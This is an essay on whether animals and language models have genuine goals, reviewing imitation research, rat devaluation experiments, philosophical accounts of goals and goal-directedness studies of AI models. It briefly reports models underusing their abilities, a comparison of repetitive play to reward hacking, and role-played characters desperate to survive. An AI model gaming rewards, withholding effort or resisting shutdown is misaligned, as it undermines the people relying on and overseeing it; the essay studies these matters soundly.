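A tutor's song is an example of desired behaviour, which contradicts Sutton's claim to Patel that animals have no such examples. Sutton could fairly respond that song learning consists of prediction and trial and error, the two processes he recognises, and that few groups of animals learn their vocalisations.

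### Whether newborns imitate

When Patel said that children imitate, Sutton asked about the first six months of life. Many psychologists had long believed that babies can imitate from birth. *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016) tested this belief with 106 infants aged one, three, six and nine weeks. At each visit, the infants saw or heard 11 displays for a minute each, including an adult sticking out her tongue, a sad face, a clicking sound and a spoon poking through a tube. The researchers counted how often the infants made each of nine gestures during each display. An infant that imitates should stick out its tongue more often when the adult does so than during the other displays.

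The infants did not imitate any gesture. They stuck out their tongues just as often at a happy face, a sad face or an open mouth as at a protruding tongue. Earlier researchers may have found imitation because a common design compared tongue protrusion with only one alternative, an open mouth. When Oostenbroek and colleagues analysed their own data that way, infants appeared to imitate at one week and at nine weeks, but the effect disappeared when they used the happy face for comparison.

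Some researchers dispute the negative result. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* (Nagy, Pilling and colleagues, 2019) analysed video of 42 newborns frame by frame and reported that they copied tongue and finger gestures. *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?*, a meta-analysis of 33 samples, found a fairly large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, but the results varied greatly between studies, and none of 13 differences in method explained why. Averaging does not remove a bias that many of the studies share, so the large study with ten comparisons for every gesture deserves more weight. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) gives another reason for doubt, since we would expect early matching to predict later social behaviour if it were the foundation of social understanding.

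The psychologist Cecilia Heyes concluded from the 2016 study that people have to learn how to imitate (2016, in *Imitation*). If she is right, some other kind of learning must come first, as Sutton claims, at least in the first months of life. But Oostenbroek and colleagues think that imitation may appear at six to eight months, so children could still do the kind of copying Patel had in mind for most of childhood.

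### Toddlers who finish what an adult could not

By 18 months, children copy more than the movements they see. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) gave 40 toddlers five unfamiliar objects, including a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard and a box with a button that sounded a buzzer when pressed with a stick. Ten toddlers watched an adult complete an act with each object. Another ten watched him try each act three times and fail because, for example, his hand slipped off the dumbbell or the stick missed the button. Two control groups saw neither the act nor an attempt.

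The toddlers who saw only failures completed an average of 4.0 of the five acts, compared with 3.8 for those who saw successes and about 1 for the controls. They usually did the right act without first repeating the adult's mistake. In a second experiment with 60 toddlers, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart after watching a person try and fail, but only 10% did so after watching a mechanical device make similar movements.

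Meltzoff concludes that toddlers understand people in terms of goals. Huang, Heyes and Charman, in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, tested simpler explanations, such as that infants discover what the objects can do by handling them, or that seeing a loop brought close to a peg gives them the idea of putting the two together. When they counted only each infant's first action, infants who had seen the complete act did better than those who had seen the failed attempt, so a failed attempt may be less informative than Meltzoff's totals suggest.

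Even if toddlers do recognise the adult's goal, that doesn't explain why they adopt it. Byrnes imagines watching a man queue for ice cream. You learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but you join the queue only if you already want some or have a social instinct to do what others do. Meltzoff's toddlers got no instructions, and the adult showed no pleasure when he succeeded. Something still made the act worth doing, perhaps an interest in the adult or just the fun of pulling a toy apart. The comparison with a machine can't show which, because if toddlers saw no goal in the machine's movements, they had no goal to adopt.

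In one control group, the adult handled the toys without any apparent purpose, for example by pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Nine of the ten toddlers in this group repeated at least one of these acts, compared with two of the 30 in the other groups. So besides copying outcomes they have not seen, toddlers can copy movements that have no useful outcome.

### The head touch

In 2002 György Gergely and colleagues reported an experiment in which infants seemed to choose what to copy. Infants aged 14 months watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Later, 69% of those who had seen her do this with her hands free used their own heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding a blanket around herself. The researchers inferred that infants judge whether an action makes sense. On this account, infants assume that a woman with free hands must have some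 reason to use her head, but that a woman with full hands has no choice.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, reproduced the difference but suspected that the blanket was distracting the infants. In an extra condition, the adult wore it throughout a five-minute warm-up, kicking a ball to the infant because her hands were full. This gave the infants more evidence that she could not use her hands, so on Gergely's account few should have copied the head touch. But 11 of 15 did (73%), about the same as when her hands were free. When the researchers instead added a distraction, bright smiley faces, to the free-hands condition, copying fell to 8 of 15, but that difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

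A third, physical explanation is that infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they lean forward, so they may find the action easier to copy from an adult whose hands are also on the table. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) reviews the evidence for this account and reports two further studies with 63 children. Just under half copied the head touch after a delay, and it made no significant difference whether the adult's hands were visible. However, the adults in these studies did not pretend to be cold, and only ten children in the first study saw free hands, so the studies could have missed a modest difference.

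The claim that infants work out which action is rational now looks weak, but a simpler finding has held up much better. In both the original experiment and Beisert's, every infant touched the lamp by hand, and many also used their heads. A learner interested only in the light would have no reason to use its head too.

### Wanting to imitate

The head touch is hard to explain if infants copy only to get results, but Byrnes also allows for social motives. Powell and Spelke (2017) cite an experiment in which five-year-olds judged that an imitator liked the person she copied more than someone she had chosen not to copy. This fits Byrnes's skateboarding example, although it shows how children interpret imitation, not why they imitate. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a similar case in chimpanzees. A snare had left one chimpanzee with an almost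 useless hand, and it scratched itself in an unusual way. The able-bodied chimpanzees that copied its technique were those that spent a lot of time with it.

These observations support Byrnes's claim that imitation is often selective and social, but they do not show that it always comes from reward. An infant might copy a head touch because seeing an action makes it easier to perform, and none of the infant experiments measured a reward signal. Byrnes also allows the motive to be unconscious and indirect, which makes his view hard to refute from behaviour alone.

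The finch is a better test because researchers can record and change its dopamine. The evidence supports him about practice, but may not support him about memorising the song, which the simulated network did without any reward. So the bird may need a reward signal to reproduce the song, but not to acquire the standard it is trying to meet.

### Rats and the value of an outcome

So far "goal" has meant a result that behaviour tends to reach, but an animal can reach a result without acting for the sake of it. A rat that presses a lever and gets food may press because it expects the food, or only because pressing has become its response to the lever. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson distinguished these possibilities with a method called outcome devaluation.

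In one experiment, researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made one of the foods repulsive to each rat by letting it eat that food and injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but withheld the food, so the rats could not learn during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Rats that had come to reject the lever food pressed less than rats that had come to reject the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness in general cannot explain the difference. The rats must have combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing produced this food, and that this food was now bad.

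More training can remove the effect of devaluation. In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed the lever less after the reward was devalued, but rats that had earned 500 did not. A history of reward can therefore produce either a goal or a habit, and one has to change the outcome's value to find out which.

Bernard Balleine and Dickinson then asked how a rat learns what an outcome is worth. One might expect hunger to make all food more valuable automatically. In 1992 Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press for an unfamiliar food, and tested them when they were hungry, again with no food coming out. Hunger made them press more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. The reverse also held: rats trained hungry and tested full slowed down only if they had previously eaten the food while full. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning.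 They had found the same with illness in 1991. After a single pairing of a sugar solution with sickness, rats kept working for the sugar until they had tasted it again and found it unpleasant. (In the 1981 experiment, repeated pairings had given the rats this chance.)

A rat therefore seems to have two kinds of evaluation. Its body reacts to food with relish or disgust, depending on its state. Its decisions use a stored value, which it has to learn from those reactions. The rat must have found out that this food is good when it is hungry; being hungry and knowing that the lever brings food are not enough. This strongly supports Sutton's view that a sense of better and worse has to be in contact with experience.

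### What has to come first

The rat's disgust and the finch's response to a wrong note are evaluations that no demonstrator taught. They support a modest version of Sutton's argument, that animals need some built-in way to judge results as good or bad in order to learn by trial and error. The stronger claim, that the particular goal must be there before learning starts, does not follow, because a finch hatches without knowing the song it will spend weeks trying to sing. With a different tutor, the finch could treat the same rendition as a mistake.

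The standard a learner copies can also contain more than the learner could easily discover alone. Patel raised this with Sutton, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting. The hunt involves so many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, that nobody could work them all out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". Copying may be a small part of what people share with squirrels, but it is a much larger part of what makes some people better hunters than others. A young hunter who tried to learn the rules about poisonous meat by trial and error could die from the first mistake.

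Pretraining resembles the finch's listening phase, except that a language model can produce what it has learned to predict without any practice, because it reads and writes the same tokens. A finch that has memorised a song must still learn which muscles to move to sing it. To do this it uses its memory as a standard, a stage the model can skip. The finch's example shows that a learned prediction can become something to aim at, but that this requires a separate mechanism that treats the learner's own departures from the prediction as errors and changes what it does next.

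## What would make a goal genuine, and how models do on the tests

Most people would accept that a young finch practising its tutor's song is trying to sing it. Language models are harder to classify, partly because people mean different things by "goal". In a survey, Millière (2026) traces the philosophical debates about these models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Some accounts of goals are based only on behaviour, some on history and some on the body, so the same network can have a goal under one account but not under another.

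### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. You can't follow a chess program's code while you play against it, but you can predict many of its moves by assuming it wants to win. Dennett did not think this assumption needed some further fact, hidden inside the machine, to make it true.

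A base model does poorly by this test if we look for one goal across everything it writes. It will continue a tenant's angry letter about a broken boiler with more complaints, and the landlord's reply with excuses. No single goal predicts both. Within the tenant's letter, though, assuming that the writer wants the boiler fixed helps a great deal to predict the text. So on Dennett's account a base model has goals within each document, and they change with the writer it is continuing. A finished assistant keeps roughly the same character from one conversation to the next, so an assumption such as "it is trying to get the program's tests to pass" stays useful for much longer.

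### Goals that come from a history

Fred Dretske held that behaviour is action only when a thought controls it, and that learning must have set up this control. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The pellets taste good, so the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present. For Dretske, the state has then become something like a belief that red pellets are there, and it causes the pecking. A thermostat has an internal state that tracks the temperature and turns on the heating, but a designer connected that state to the heating, so on his view the thermostat does not act. Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should count for more than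 design or evolution.

Ruth Millikan and others use a thing's history to explain how it can have a standard. A heart is supposed to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped animals survive. Training resembles natural selection in that it keeps the weights that had the right effects. The function of a base model's weights would then be to predict text, and a model that predicts the wrong word would be making a mistake by that standard. This is more than Sutton allows, but it is only a standard for predictions. It doesn't show that the model has goals, since hearts can also work well or badly and nobody thinks they have goals.

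Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from labelled pictures to sort images into 1,000 categories. Some of its internal states correlate with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" in those states partly because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it does not seem to be pursuing anything.

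What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is sensitivity to instrumental value: its training never strengthened an output because of what the output made possible later. Some forms of RL do this explicitly. In Q-learning, a standard method, the system keeps an estimate Q of the total future reward for each action in each situation, and corrects it by

error = R + γQ(next) − Q(now)

R is the immediate reward, Q(next) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose a chess program gives up a pawn, a move it had valued at 4. It gets no immediate reward, but it values its best next move at 10. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 9 − 4, or +5, so the program raises its estimate for giving up the pawn even though the move brought no immediate reward.

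A base model fails Butlin's test because its outputs affect its inputs only when it is in use, so it couldn't learn to exploit that effect during pretraining. Butlin adds that even a model that looked several words ahead would not be an agent if it did so only to predict the next word better. But he counts a system shaped by RL as an agent even after its weights stop changing, because the earlier learning still explains what it does. This contradicts Sutton's view that a system has to keep learning.

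Whether a finished assistant passes the test depends on what we count as one output. If each token is an output, RL from human feedback rewards tokens for where they led. If the whole answer is one output, and the next prompt doesn't depend on it, the training is closer to a bandit problem, which Butlin does not think is enough for agency. Training in which the model runs code and reads the results passes either way.

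The hardest case for accounts of this kind is a system trained by supervised learning to copy the recorded behavior of an RL-trained system. Butlin accepts that the original is an agent and the copy is not, although they behave alike. The case is fairly realistic, since developers now fine-tune some assistants on answers that other models wrote. It also shows that a system's training history is a poor guide to what it will do next. Butlin's account is more useful for explaining where a standard came from than for predicting whether a system will act on it.

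### Goals that keep a body going

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply a stricter account, drawn from theories of life and embodied minds. It requires an agent to maintain itself as an individual, be the source of its interactions with its surroundings, and generate its own norms. A bacterium swimming towards sugar does all of this. If it finds no sugar it will eventually fall apart, so sugar is good for it regardless of what anyone thinks. A language model is not the product of its own activity, and nothing it writes repairs or feeds the network. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that it is not an autonomous agent. Training on reward would not change this, since the reward is a number that somebody else chose.

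This is a good explanation of why anything matters to a bacterium, but it is less convincing as a requirement for every goal. People do crosswords, which contribute nothing to their survival, and some go on hunger strike. A defender could reply that only a living thing could have come to care about crosswords or politics. The body would then explain how our goals arose, but we would still not know whether a system without a body could acquire goals another way.

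### Why behaviour alone is too weak a test

Doing exactly what would best achieve a goal does not prove that a system has that goal. A result in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out a reward from behaviour, shows why. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal, meaning that no other policy would earn more. They found that a reward that is the same everywhere makes any policy optimal.

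Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Its total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The robot gets 10 whether it cleans the floor, spins on the spot or falls down the stairs, so all three behaviors are optimal.

Ng and Russell's general condition is that for every alternative action a,

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

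R lists the reward in each state, P gives the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, Pₐ gives those probabilities for the alternative action, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP)⁻¹R is the expected total discounted reward from each state. The condition requires that no alternative action would lead, on average, to better states than the policy's own action. If the reward is c everywhere, every state is worth c/(1 − γ), so the left side is zero for any policy.

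Banning constant rewards would still leave a trivial solution at the other extreme. If a system gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, it perfectly pursues a goal that nobody would have thought of.

These results show that we can't infer a goal merely because some reward exists that the behaviour maximises, or tell which goal a system has from its behaviour in one setting. A mouse that turns left and finds cheese may want cheese or may simply turn left, and we can test which by moving the cheese. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite a proof that an observer who can design new environments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent sees everything relevant and always acts optimally. They doubt that language models meet these conditions.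 A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability or has a false belief, and a model with other goals may behave well during a test because doing so serves those goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more pessimistic about behavioural measures. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary, they argue that such measures fail when the goal is vague, the situation is uncertain, or several agents are involved. Most things people ask assistants to do have at least one of these features.

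### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They calculate how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random:

goal-directedness = average of [ln q(action taken) − ln(1 / number of possible actions)]

Here q is the probability of the action under the assumed goal. To calculate it, MacDermott and colleagues imagine an agent that pursues the goal with some level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible, then choose the skill level that best fits the observed behavior.

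Take a mouse that can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent also goes to the cheese with a probability of 0.8, so the average of ln q is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible with two options. (So does one that always runs away from it, because "avoids cheese" is just as good a prediction.)

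A constant reward scores zero on this measure because it gives no reason to expect one action more than another, so it predicts no better than guessing. A system also scores zero for any goal about something it cannot affect. A network in pretraining cannot affect the text to come, so the measure gives it no goals about that text, which agrees with Sutton.

The tailor-made reward is still a problem if goals can be about the system's own actions, because every policy without randomness then gets the top score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. The observer has to pick a goal further removed from the output, such as whether a program runs. The goal also has to be hard to reach for a policy to score highly. In a small simulated world with a cliff, the researchers enlarged the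 target area from one square to four, and the best policy's score for reaching it fell because more policies would have reached it anyway.

The number describes behaviour in the situations the observer sampled. Two goals can fit that behaviour equally well but imply different behaviour in other situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an observer might tell real goals from accidental ones by changing the situation, or by finding out what the network computes.

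### Four marks to look for

The accounts disagree about what a goal is, but they suggest some common things to test:

1. **New means.** When something blocks the usual route to an outcome, the system finds another.
2. **Response to worth.** When the outcome stops being worth having, the system stops working for it without needing fresh training, as the rats did after the food made them ill.
3. **An internal cause.** Some state inside the system stands for the outcome, and changing that state changes what the system does.
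4. **Stability.** The same goal predicts behaviour when the wording, the setting or other irrelevant details change.

No test of this kind could satisfy someone who thinks only a living body has goals. To apply Butlin's account, we would also need to know which stage of training produced the behaviour. A fifth distinction, between a model taking its goal from the prompt and having one of its own, matters for the dispute between Sutton and Patel.

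The list does not include what a model writes about its goals. A base model will write "I want" for any character, and Lin warns against treating fluent style as evidence of desires. Models can also be wrong about themselves. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but its internal activity showed that it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

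### Do models try as hard as they can?

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They first measured how well a model did each part of a task by itself, used this to predict how well it would do the whole task if it used its full ability, and compared that with what it did:

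goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

Suppose a model is asked to build a tall tower. A random builder averages 15 cm, and the model's skills are good enough to average 18 cm. If it averages 17 cm, it scores 2/3. A less skilled model that uses its skills fully scores 1.

The tasks used three to five simulated blocks. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks without knowing their heights. It could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%, and the model was told that repeated readings would help. Other tasks asked for two towers of nearly equal height. In the versions where the model had to build them step by step, the simulation replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with a Wikipedia extract.

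Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most did not use their full ability, usually because they measured too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score.

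In a separate test of persistence, the model had to build a tower from 15 blocks. The tower fell partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models that scored well on the main tasks also tended to rebuild, although the Gemini models did not fit this pattern. This is some evidence of stability, because the models ranked in much the same order on quite different tasks. It is weaker evidence about finding new means, since rebuilding the tower only requires repeating the same steps.

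The researchers also tried changing how much the result mattered. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse when the prompt said its answer did not matter and better when the prompt urged it on, though still well below its estimated ability. Unlike a rat that works less for food it has learned to dislike, the model worked less because of a sentence in its prompt, and a good predictor of text would also expect poor work to follow such a sentence.

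All of these goals came from the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may have given the models other aims, such as keeping answers short, which would compete with careful measuring. If so, a low score shows a conflict between goals rather than the lack of a goal. The study tested finished assistants but not their base models, so we can't tell which stage of training made them careful or careless. The models are now well out of date, and the study left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the simulation's replies.

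### Finding a way through a maze

Arghal and colleagues studied both a model's behaviour and its internal workings. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and in layout from open floor to full mazes. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It always chose an optimal move on open grids, but did so only two-thirds of the time in the densest mazes.

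When the researchers rotated a map, reflected it, or swapped the start and the goal, the results did not change significantly. A habit such as "usually go right" could not have produced such consistent results, so the model's moves depended on where the goal was.

They then added a key. In some grids a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model fetched the key and got through every time. In others they removed the door, so the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the wrong moves it made there, 75% were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

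These results bear on whether the model responds to what an outcome is worth, though the experiment was not designed as a devaluation test. Without the door, the key lost its value, and the model mostly stopped collecting it but was still drawn to it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not always override this association. If they are right, the goal of reaching the square came from the prompt, while the attraction to the key came from training. That attraction looks more like a habit than a second goal, since it served no purpose in the task.

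To look for an internal cause, the researchers trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and located the model and the goal to within about two squares. The researchers trained other probes to predict the model's coming moves. These predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time just after the model had reasoned about it, compared with 25% for guessing. They predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7% of the time from the model's activity before it reasoned, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

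On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map that the probes reconstructed. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of its mistakes came from an imprecise internal map of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches must be luck, because on an open grid two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move has a good chance of being right on a slightly different map. Consistent with this, the share was 88% on the most open grids that produced any errors and 37% in full mazes.

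A probe can also find information that the model does not use. To test for this, the researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a run in which the goal or the model was on another square. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, either where the model was reading the map or just before it answered. Overwriting every layer at the map is close to giving the model a different map, so the result is weak evidence about whether a particular state holds the goal. GPT-OSS-20B had also been through every stage of its training before the study began, and the experiment does not separate the effects of those stages.

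### Planned rhymes

The best evidence for an internal cause comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had guessed that it would write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

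They then changed that activity. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they inserted an unrelated word into 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time and often wrote the whole line so that the word made sense. The change had an effect only at the line break. An internal state represented an outcome several words away and determined the steps toward it.

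Switching to "habit" also looks like finding new means, since the model still rhymed after losing its first choice. But the model also used inserted words that didn't rhyme, even though the purpose of planning a word was to rhyme. When the first line of a poem ended in "light", it ended the second with the inserted word "green". A person who noticed this would probably change the word. In these cases, whatever made the model choose rhyming words did not check whether the inserted word rhymed.

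The goal of rhyming came from the user's prompt, but the model chose the particular word. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finished assistant, but we might expect pretraining alone to produce this kind of planning, because a network that has settled on "rabbit" by the line break can better predict the words that lead up to it. Butlin described almost exactly this possibility in 2022 and refused to count it as agency. It comes much closer to counting as agency on Dretske's account, because the internal state causes the words in virtue of what it represents. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their method missed some plans.

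### Letting models choose

In the tests so far, somebody else set the task. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models pick their own tasks in a game that 175 people had already played. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions to brew and then guessed its recipe, an ordered sequence of two or four ingredients. Players learned only whether the guess was right. After some practice, they had 144 turns to use as they liked. They then took a surprise test on all the recipes, plus two new ones that they could work out from the others. Nobody had told the people about the test or offered them anything for learning the recipes, so any effort to learn them was largely their own idea.

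People explored, often moving on once they had solved a potion. They were right on 40% of their free turns and scored 64% on the recipes in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B were right more often than people during the free turns, when they tended to find a potion that worked and keep brewing it, but they did worse on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout and preferred the easier potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people. It tried all the potions, returned to them in cycles, and got nearly every recipe right in the test, but its 50 runs were much more alike than the 175 people were.

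Molinaro and colleagues compare the repetition to reward hacking, because the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback that earned them nothing. But repetition might also be a reasonable way to pursue a different goal, since a player who only wants to succeed on each turn should keep using a recipe that works. People seem to have wanted to learn the recipes, while GPT-5 behaved as if it wanted each attempt to succeed. The game cannot confirm this reading, because the value of a success never changed. One way to test it would be to tell players halfway through that repeated potions no longer count, and see who stops making them.

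The choices were fairly stable. The main differences remained when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words, although Claude performed much better with the acrobatics. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their success rates but hardly changed which goals GPT-5 chose, and telling models to act like the student participants had little effect. The researchers also connected GPT-5.4, a newer model that can operate a computer, to an on-screen version identical to the human experiment, and reached the same conclusions.

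The game supplied the potions, but the preference for repeating one or exploring them all came from the model. The study is therefore the clearest case here of something like a goal that the prompt did not set, though a modest one. Tests of whether models have consistent preferences between outcomes, discussed later, are more demanding.

The study also offers a little evidence about training, because one of its models, Centaur, was further trained to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments. If imitating choices were enough to learn how people set goals for themselves, Centaur should have behaved the most like people of the five models. But it succeeded less often than people did and changed potions more often. This is only one model, and it might just need more or better examples. The other four had been through several kinds of training, so we can't tell whether RL taught GPT-5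 to settle for a sure success or whether it already had that tendency. To find out, researchers would have to give the same game to one model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after RL. A base model would need the game written as a record for it to continue, and its choices might depend heavily on what sort of player the record seemed to describe.

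## How predicting text can give a model the goals of its writers

A base model's choices in a game depend on which player's text it seems to be continuing, because a text contains evidence about who wrote it and why. People write to get things done, such as selling a car, warning other buyers or getting a boiler mended, and what they want affects which words come next. A network that can work out a writer's aim will predict those words better than one that cannot.

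In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models can learn to model the people who write their training text. A person's beliefs about how things are and desires about how they should be lead to an intention to communicate something, and that intention produces the words. The network is trained only on the words, without labels for the writers' aims, but it can infer what kind of person would write them and use that to predict what that person would write next.

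### A seller and a reviewer

Suppose a text about a vacuum cleaner is equally likely to come from its seller or from a critical reviewer. It contains the sentence "It is louder than you might expect", which a reviewer is four times as likely to write. The odds that the writer is a reviewer were 1 to 1 and are now 4 to 1, or 0.8 to 0.2. Suppose also that the probability of the next word being "avoid" is 0.5 if the writer is the reviewer and 0.05 if it is the seller, who might be about to write "avoid cheap imitations". The model should then give

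P("avoid") = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41

A model that did not use the sentence about noise would give "avoid" a probability of 0.275. If the next word is "avoid", the loss is 0.89 with the clue and 1.29 without it. Over billions of such cases, pretraining favours weights that produce this kind of inference, although the network need not calculate it explicitly.

If the model now writes the next word itself, it draws "avoid" with a probability of 0.41. It then treats that word as further evidence about who is writing. "Avoid" is ten times as likely from the reviewer, so the odds rise to 40 to 1, and from then on the model writes almost entirely as a reviewer. If it draws some other word, the odds fall to about 2 to 1 and the seller remains a real possibility. Andreas points out that people don't write this way. A person has an aim before starting, whereas the model acquires one gradually,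 and partly by chance, as it draws each token.

### Evidence that models infer aims

Andreas demonstrated the mechanism with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labeling who wrote which. A simple probe could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average for the first type of author, 89% of what the network wrote was consistent with that type. Without this change, the network wrote like each type about a third of the time, so as a whole it had no single consistent set of beliefs.

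Something similar happens with real text. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. They found a single neuron that tracked whether the writer was praising or complaining, and they could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing that neuron's value.

A study of truthfulness is closer to the question of goals. Stephanie Lin and colleagues collected questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt said that the answers came from a Professor Smith after careful thought, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts said anything about the test questions, so the model must already have had many of the right answers and given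 them more often when the supposed writer wanted to be right. (It may also have picked up a style of writing that tends to go with correct answers, which would not require it to represent anyone's aim.)

These models are old, but *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) reports a related result for six newer ones. Probes of a model's internal activity could detect whether a person wanted something recognised or evaluated, even in the base models. Three of the six did not act on the distinction by default. A model can therefore represent what somebody wants without acting on it.

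### Simulator, role player, predictor or imitator

Most people in this debate could accept all of these results. They disagree about whether the inferred goals belong to the model.

The pseudonymous writer janus, in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, compares a language model to the laws of physics and its characters to the things that happen under those laws. These laws determine how a ball rolls down a hill, but they have no goal of getting it to the bottom. Similarly, a model can write as a seller determined to sell a vacuum cleaner and as a reviewer disappointed by it, without itself favoring or opposing the vacuum cleaner.

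In *Nature* in 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues similarly proposed that an assistant is playing a role. In their example, an assistant playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. If the player gives up, the assistant names an object that fits its answers so far. But if that last reply is generated again, the assistant may name a different object that fits equally well. A person would have had one object in mind from the start, but the model kept several possibilities open, just as it did with the seller and the reviewer. Shanahan and colleagues think role play can still be dangerous, because a system playing a character who is desperate to survive could do as much harm as a person who really is.

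In the 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to calling these models imitators. He imagines a web page that lists scrambled codes called hashes, each followed by the text used to make it. The writer could easily compute each hash from the text, but a predictor sees the hash first and would have to reverse a function that cryptographers designed to be irreversible. Perfect prediction can thus require abilities that no writer had, and the predictor may be very unlike the people it predicts. Yudkowsky is right about what the training loss rewards, but in practice a network can still have a high loss on lines like these while improving elsewhere, so the example does not show how unlike people real networks are.

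In *Foom & Doom 2*, however, Byrnes argues that a model which learns to act as people do also picks up the wants, habits and beliefs behind their actions. Unlike the person watching the ice cream queue, the model needs no reason of its own to join in. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he concludes that models that work by imitation are not ruthless by default, because most of the people they imitate are not.

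Byrnes and janus differ little about base models. Both expect a base model's text to show human-like goals, and both can accept that these goals change from one document to the next. Whether to call the goals the model's own matters more once training has made the model produce the same character nearly every time.

### Does a predictor want to predict well?

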